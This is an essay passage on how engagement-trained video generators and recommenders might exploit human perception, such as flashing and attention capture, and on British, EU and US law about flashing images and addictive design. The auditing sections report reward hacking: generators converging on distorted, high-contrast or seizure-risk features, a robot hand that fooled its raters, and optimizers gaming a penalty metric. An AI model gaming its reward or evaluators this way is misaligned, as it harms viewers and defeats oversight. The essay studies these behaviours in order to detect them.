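A test for attention capture would mistake some guilty pleasures for capture. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed the articles they "actually" wanted more than the ones that matched their ideals, and some people may describe their ideals in order to look good. Stated preferences have other faults. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side.

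### Testing one visual feature at a time

None of these endorsement experiments changed how a picture looked. People may regret reading celebrity gossip because of the subject, which has nothing to do with vision. To find a perceptual exploit, a platform would need to show randomly chosen viewers two versions of the same video that differed in one visual feature, such as a flickering border. It would then measure the change in engagement, ΔE, and the change in endorsement, ΔV. The suspicious result is:

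$$\Delta E > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta V \le 0$$

A feature that raised both would probably be giving people something they value.

The test is practical for a large platform. If 70 per cent of viewers say they are satisfied with the plain version, detecting a drop of 5 percentage points would take about 1,340 answers per version, by the rule for comparing rates. If one viewer in a hundred answered, each version would need 134,000 views. Showing that satisfaction had not risen at all would take more. The method is therefore too slow for screening every clip, but a platform could use it to settle whether a particular feature is an exploit.

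### Penalties and filters

Once a platform has a measure, m, and a limit, T, it can use them in two ways. A penalty subtracts something from the reward, R, when a clip goes over the limit, and a filter rejects the clip:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Penalty:}\quad & \max_x\ R(x) - \lambda \max(0,\ m(x) - T) \\
\text{Filter:}\quad & \max_x\ R(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x) \le T
\end{aligned}
$$

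Suppose extra flashing or capture adds 0.10 to a clip's reward and puts the clip 0.1 over the limit. With a penalty weight, λ, of 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.05 and leaves a net gain of 0.05, so the optimizer keeps the stimulus. A filter would reject the clip however much reward the stimulus added. The penalty would outweigh the gain only if λ were above 1, and λ would have to be larger if the stimulus added more reward for the same excess.

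Engineers often choose such weights by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They mainly criticize penalties on the whole measured quantity, whereas the one above applies only to the overshoot and can enforce the limit if the weight is large enough. But their objection that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, applies here too. An engineer who cut λ from 1.2 to 0.5 to improve the click rate would have let the stimulus back in without changing the official limit.

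One alternative is to let the weight rise for as long as clips break the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(m - T)\right)$$

With a step size, η, of 2 and a constant overshoot of 0.1, the weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.1, where the stimulus would no longer give a net benefit. Kuaishou's system adjusts the weights on its quality and relevance minimums in a similar way. Ramirez and colleagues caution that a limit met in training may not be met on new data, so a platform would still have to check the finished clips.

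A hard filter makes sense for flashing because the harm is serious and flashing can be measured well. A penalty on flashing below the filter's limit can then reduce the number of clips that fall just under it. According to Jordan and Vanderheiden, TikTok already screens uploads for flashing and lets viewers skip the clips it flags.

A hard filter on capture would reject newsreaders and pages of text. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a quantity that is only a preference, and a small penalty on capture might be tolerable. But it would also reward the optimizer for lowering the measured score without reducing capture. If the penalty depended on how tightly gaze clustered in ViASNet's predictions, a generator might learn to scatter captions around the frame while keeping whatever held people's attention. At present, capture measures are more useful for auditing an optimizer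 than for training one.

### Auditing the optimizer

Auditors can look for changes that engagement training causes without having to decide how much capture is acceptable. The platform would save a copy of its generator before this training, give both versions the same requests, and compare the flashing, contrast, colour, motion, cutting speed and faces in the resulting videos. A feature that appeared in 3 per cent of videos before training and 18 per cent afterwards would deserve a closer look. For a system that only ranks existing clips, the platform could compare the clips it shows with a random sample of those it could have shown.

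Reward-trained generators tend to converge on odd features. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained on a score for human preference moved towards vivid, over-saturated colours, while one trained on an object detector's score made simpler scenes centred on objects. All the rewards tested led to distorted shapes, such as duplicated limbs. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists high-contrast artifacts and repetitive textures among the usual results. High-contrast, repetitive stripes can provoke seizures. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a search for the highest reward alone narrows to a few high-scoring patterns. A loss of variety is therefore a warning sign even if the auditor did not anticipate the particular feature.

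A generator may also converge on sharper pictures or clearer subtitles, so convergence does not prove that a feature is an exploit. The auditor would have to remove the feature from some videos and measure engagement and endorsement with and without it.

That test should use people the system was not tuned to. Khambatta and colleagues checked their models this way, predicting each person's preferences with models trained only on other people's data. If a border increases clicks only among the viewers whose data trained the system, the system may have fitted their habits or a chance pattern. If it also increases clicks among new viewers without making them more satisfied, a general quirk of perception becomes a more likely explanation. But auditors shouldn't try out suspected seizure triggers on the public, so flashing videos should go through the flash test first.

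The audit measure also has to stay out of training. In the same study of image generators, the human-preference score was higher for the clean image than for one with visible artifacts in only 108 of 202 pairs, so it was unlikely to expose the artifacts that training on it produced. A detector designed to find artifacts got 80 per cent right. Adding that detector to the training reward raised a separate realism score from 0.45 to 0.58, but an auditor would then need a different detector, as with flash analysers.

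*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes a working example of this separation. Some AI models judged the animations during training and others judged the final results. People who checked the judgements agreed with them on 100 per cent of the original model's animations, 88.2 per cent after a first round of training and 88.7 per cent after reward training. The steady agreement over the last two stages is reassuring. The initial 100 per cent may only mean that the original model's failures were easy to recognise.

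Separation is harder on a live platform because a recommender learns from whatever viewers do, including during a test. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave randomly chosen users more videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Their late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and their overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning that some users liked celebrity videos and showing them more. The random assignment makes the increase convincing, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct. An audit that showed people flickering borders could teach the recommender to favour them, so the platform should delete responses to the audit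 from its training data.

### Legitimate uses of salience

Any limit on salience would affect people who use it for good reasons. Theeuwes devised the distraction task after a road engineer asked which of two conspicuous traffic signs drivers would look at first. A warning sign is meant to capture the attention of people who are thinking about something else, so it would score badly on almost every measure above. So would a fire alarm with a strobe for deaf people, although its flashes also need limits. High contrast helps people with poor eyesight to read, and subtitles draw the eyes even of viewers who don't need them.

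Artists use strong colours and unsettling patterns on purpose. Research on colour and discomfort found some contemporary art uncomfortable to look at, so a limit on colour differences might keep such art off a platform. Advertisers have a weaker case for using striking images, but an advertisement has to be noticed to be useful, and centring the product in the frame deceives no one. A general limit would also favour established brands, which people recognise without a striking picture.

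Another objection is that the viewer should decide. People in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed the tempting article more, and someone may simply want an evening of light entertainment. A platform could respect this by letting viewers set their own limits, though it would have to make the setting easy to find.

Auditing how a generator's output changes after training avoids some of these problems because it doesn't judge individual designers' choices. Someone who puts a red triangle on a video about avalanche safety has a reason for it. If a generator starts adding red triangles to shampoo advertisements after training on clicks, the platform should find out why.

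## Laws and rules on flashing images and manipulative design

Few laws require a platform to run flash tests or audit its generator, though it could choose to do both. Britain has detailed rules on flashing images, but even there the duties depend on where an image appears.

| Where the picture appears | Main British rule on flashing | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Television programme | Precautions to keep the risk low, usually by following the technical limits | Broadcaster |
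| Advertisement, including online | No effects likely to harm photosensitive people | Advertiser |
| Cinema film | Warnings where needed | Film-maker and distributor |
| Public body's website | The WCAG flash limit | Public body |
| Ordinary post on social media | No technical limit, but an offence if the sender intends harm | Sender |

The last row covers most of what people see in a feed.

### Television, contracts and advertising

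Rule 2.12 of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code (2019) requires television broadcasters to keep the risk to photosensitive viewers low, which they normally do by following Ofcom's technical limits. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section 2* (2017) lets them give a warning instead of following the limits only if there is an editorial justification. News footage of a politician surrounded by camera flashes might qualify, but a strobe effect used only because an editor liked it probably wouldn't.

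The ITU standard behind these limits is guidance, so it becomes mandatory only when a regulator adopts it or a buyer writes it into a contract.

Buyers' terms can be stricter than the law. Warner Bros. Discovery's *Photosensitive Epilepsy Certification* (2022) sets out the American media company's requirements for producers who deliver programmes to it. Until 2024, the company ran a second analyser on any programme that failed the first, and a producer could overturn a failure with a passing certificate from another approved analyser. Since June 2024, the company has rejected any programme that fails its own automated test. Because analysers can disagree, producers could previously look for one that would pass their programme. The new policy prevents this but gives producers less protection against a false alarm.

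Clearcast's *Flash Checklist (PSE)* describes a similar policy for British television advertisements, which Clearcast checks before broadcast. An advertisement has to pass all of Clearcast's own checks, even if it has a certificate from elsewhere.

British advertising rules also apply outside television. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is the industry's self-regulator. Its *Flashing images in advertising* directs advertisers to Ofcom's technical limits as well as the advertising codes, and the ASA asks Ofcom's specialists for advice when a complaint about flashing seems serious. Outsmart, the trade body for outdoor advertising, has a policy called *Out of Home and Photosensitive Epilepsy (Flashing Images)* (2024). It quotes the rule for non-broadcast advertisements, which requires marketers to take particular care to avoid visual effects "likely to adversely affect" people with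 photosensitive epilepsy.

That wording depends on an advertisement's likely effect, so it would cover a dangerous one even if nobody had told the generator to use flashes. Enforcement is weaker, because the ASA would usually need a complaint and few people may see any one version of a personalised advertisement.

### Accessibility law

Several laws adopt WCAG, the web standard with its own flash limit. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires American federal agencies to meet one version, and regulations from 2018 require British public bodies to meet a later one. The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025 and extends accessibility duties to private businesses such as online shops. It also requires the phones and computers it covers to avoid triggering photosensitive seizures.

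These laws give viewers of a video feed little protection. The European Act doesn't list social networks among the services it covers, although a shop inside one could count as e-commerce. It also exempts third-party content that a business doesn't fund, develop or control, which includes most clips that users upload. A business that generated its own product videos would find it harder to claim this exemption.

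### Lightning in *The Odyssey*

In July 2026, early viewers of Christopher Nolan's film *The Odyssey* complained about a scene in which lightning repeatedly lights up the screen. In *The Odyssey Has A Scene That Is Giving People Headaches*, an article for the games site Kotaku, Shepard (2026) quotes one viewer who said the flashing lasted 60 to 90 seconds. Another still had a headache an hour after leaving the cinema. Shepard hadn't noticed a problem, but a friend at the same showing had to look away.

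The article reports discomfort but no seizures, and nobody quoted in it had run a flash test on the scene. The ITU warns that flashing for more than five seconds may be dangerous even when it stays within the ITU's limits. If the viewer's estimate is right and the flashing was nearly continuous, it lasted far longer than that.

Some American cinemas reportedly put up warnings, but Shepard saw none at an Alamo Drafthouse showing. American federal law sets no flash limit for cinema films, so the cinemas and the distributor decided whether to warn audiences.

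In Britain, Ofcom's code doesn't apply to cinemas. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates films by age, and its guidelines make film-makers and distributors responsible for identifying films that need a flashing warning. If its examiners notice strong flashing, they tell the distributor and can make a warning a condition of the rating. The BBFC's entry for *The Odyssey* (2026) includes a warning that flashing images may affect people susceptible to photosensitive epilepsy. The warning comes last in a detailed list headed "may contain spoilers", after the notes on violence, language and smoking, and the short summary at the top mentions only "strong violence". A photosensitive person who avoids spoilers could easily miss it.

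The same scene would face a stricter rule on television. A British broadcaster would have to keep it within the technical limits or justify showing it with a warning. Warner Bros. Discovery would send it back if it failed the company's test.

### The British offence of sending flashing images

In 2020, internet trolls sent flashing images to Zach Eagling, an eight-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy who was doing a sponsored walk for charity. The Epilepsy Society's *#ZachsLaw* describes the campaign that followed. In 2021, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended making it an offence to send such images to a person with epilepsy in order to cause a seizure. The Epilepsy Society believes the resulting law was the first in the world written specifically to protect people with epilepsy.

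Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) came into force on 31 January 2024 and applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It defines flashing images by their effect, as images that carry a risk of causing a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. Prosecutors therefore don't need to show that a GIF broke a broadcast limit. They do need to prove that the sender had no reasonable excuse and intended harm, in one of two situations:

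- The sender could reasonably have foreseen that someone with epilepsy would be among the viewers, and intended such a person to suffer harm.
- The sender believed that a particular person, whom they knew or suspected to have epilepsy, would or might see the images, and intended that person to suffer harm.

Parliament went further than the Law Commission had recommended. Harm includes alarm or distress as well as a seizure, and the first situation covers a public post aimed at nobody in particular. The offence also covers links to flashing images, and applies whether a GIF plays automatically or only after a tap. A separate offence covers showing someone the images on a device, for example by holding up a phone. The maximum sentence for either offence is five years in prison.

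It is unclear how often prosecutors have used the law. In March 2025, an MP asked how many people had been charged under each of the Act's communications offences. Sackman (2025), in *Crime*, replied for the Ministry of Justice by pointing to a public database and the code for the flashing offence, without giving a number. Attenborough (2025), in *Hundreds charged with online ‘speech crimes’ under Online Safety Act*, reported that prosecutors had charged 292 people with communications offences under the Act and courts had convicted 67, according to figures *The Telegraph* obtained from the Crown Prosecution Service. The article, published by the Free Speech Union, which campaigns against such offences, mentions false and threatening messages but gives no separate figure for flashing images, so the totals don't show whether anyone had been convicted of sending them.

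### Why the offence leaves out an optimizer

Suppose an advertising system learns that rapid flashes raise clicks, makes a video full of them and shows it to a million people. Anyone could foresee that some viewers will have epilepsy. But the engineers wanted clicks and the advertiser wanted sales, and neither wanted to hurt a viewer. The software isn't a person who can commit a crime, so nobody has the required intent.

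The Act also protects the platform directly, because the provider of an internet service "by means of which a communication is sent" does not count as the sender. Parliament presumably had in mind companies that carry other people's messages. The wording could also cover a platform that generated the video itself, although a court might read it more narrowly.

An advertiser's legal position could depend on what they knew. English courts allow a jury to find intent when a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, even if it wasn't the aim. This principle might cover an advertiser who learned that a video had caused several seizures and then paid to show it to ten million more people, but it would not cover someone who had never tested the video for flashes. The CPS's guidance for prosecutors, *Communications Offences*, states that a message may also involve other crimes, including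 offences against the person. Recklessness is enough for some of those, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that a particular person foresaw a risk of harm.

The Act's separate duties for platforms don't close the gap. The *Online Safety Act new criminal offences circular* notes that platforms must have systems to manage illegal content, with Ofcom as the regulator. A flashing video is illegal content under these duties only if the platform has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including intent. For bots, section 192 of the Act bases that inference on the mental state of the person assumed to control them. This works for a troll who automates an attack, but the people assumed to control an optimizer would be engineers who wanted clicks.

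### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering perceptual exploits because it bans certain manipulative techniques even if nobody intended harm. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines that same month explaining how it interprets each element of the ban, but they don't bind the courts.

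The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that are technically visible but appear too briefly for people to notice consciously. Under Ofcom's guidance on subliminal broadcasting, an image that viewers can see, however briefly, is not subliminal. A single-frame picture could therefore count as subliminal under the European guidelines but not under the British ones.

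A flickering border that people plainly notice isn't subliminal under either. It would have to count as purposefully manipulative, and the Commission's reading of "purposefully" can cover a system that found the trick by itself. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended, for instance because they "game" the human feedback used in training. The robot hand that fooled its raters in 2017 had learned from such feedback. The guidelines also give an example of sensory manipulation, in which background sounds or images alter a person's mood.

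The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The words "or the effect" matter most for an optimizer, because they mean a regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

In the invented example of two thumbnails, the border raised the click rate from 5.0 to 5.3 per cent, so at least 5.6 per cent of the clicks on the flickering version would not have happened without the flicker. The platform's own test would be good evidence of this, since it showed the two versions to similar viewers. It is much less clear that a border appreciably impairs an informed decision, because people who clicked could still read the title and close the video. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices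 that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small effects can add up to significant harm. The provider doesn't have to intend the harm, but the preamble makes an allowance for distortion caused by factors outside the system and beyond the provider's control, if the provider could not reasonably have foreseen them. A quirk that a system learned from its own reward would be hard to describe as an outside factor.

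Attention capture and seizures each fit only part of this test. A border that attracts extra clicks changes a decision, but a few wasted seconds are not significant harm. A regulator would need evidence that such tricks make people lose sleep or money over months, and experiments on capture haven't measured that. A seizure is clearly significant harm, but the flashes act directly on the brain rather than through a decision. The ban would fit a seizure better if the flashing had also persuaded the person to click or keep watching.

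A company's legal position would be weaker if an audit showed that its generator had begun adding flicker, that the flicker raised clicks and that viewers were worse off, because the company could no longer call the effect unforeseeable. This gives companies a reason to fix what an audit finds, but it may also tempt some not to run one.

### Addictive design in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act may suit both problems better, because it applies even when no one's decision has been distorted. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and consider how their recommendation and advertising systems contribute. Seizures caused by generated advertisements would count, as would a feed that kept children awake. However, the Act sets no limit on flashing, so a platform could argue about how much testing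 is enough.

The Commission has so far used these duties against the structure of feeds. In February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender. TikTok called the findings false and meritless and said it would challenge them. It has a right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission's case against Meta, opened in May 2024, also covers addictive design on Facebook and Instagram.

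The features named in the TikTok finding determine what a user sees next and how much effort it takes to stop. None of them is a visual stimulus such as a flicker, a colour or a sudden movement. Changing them could still weaken a perceptual exploit indirectly, since without autoplay, users wouldn't be exposed to flashes in a video they hadn't chosen to play.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. It held a public consultation in 2025 on addictive design, deceptive interfaces and unfair personalisation, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Technology companies' trade groups argued that existing laws already cover most of these practices and that the EU should enforce them before adding more. This argument is reasonable when applied to autoplay, which the Commission is already pursuing, but weaker for perceptual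 exploits, because the existing ban on manipulation fits them poorly.

### The American cases

American plaintiffs have relied mainly on consumer protection and product liability law. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively. The complaint covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "like" counts. It also covers face-altering filters, which the states say promote body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

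The filters are the closest thing to a visual stimulus in these cases, but the alleged harm comes from comparing oneself with an edited face rather than from a reflex such as turning towards a flash. Meta said it was disappointed that the states had sued instead of working with companies on standards, and that it had already introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

Families and school districts have brought thousands of related claims. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, rejected the verdict. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on one app, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media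 site.

The jury didn't have to decide whether any particular image exploited a weakness of human vision. Plaintiffs' lawyers also have a reason to avoid such claims, because American law gives platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects many choices about what to publish. Plaintiffs have therefore concentrated on design features separable from content. A flickering border that a platform added to every thumbnail might count as a design feature, but flashes inside a user's video would look much more like content. A video generated by the platform's own software would be harder to attribute to a user, so the protection for users' posts might not apply.
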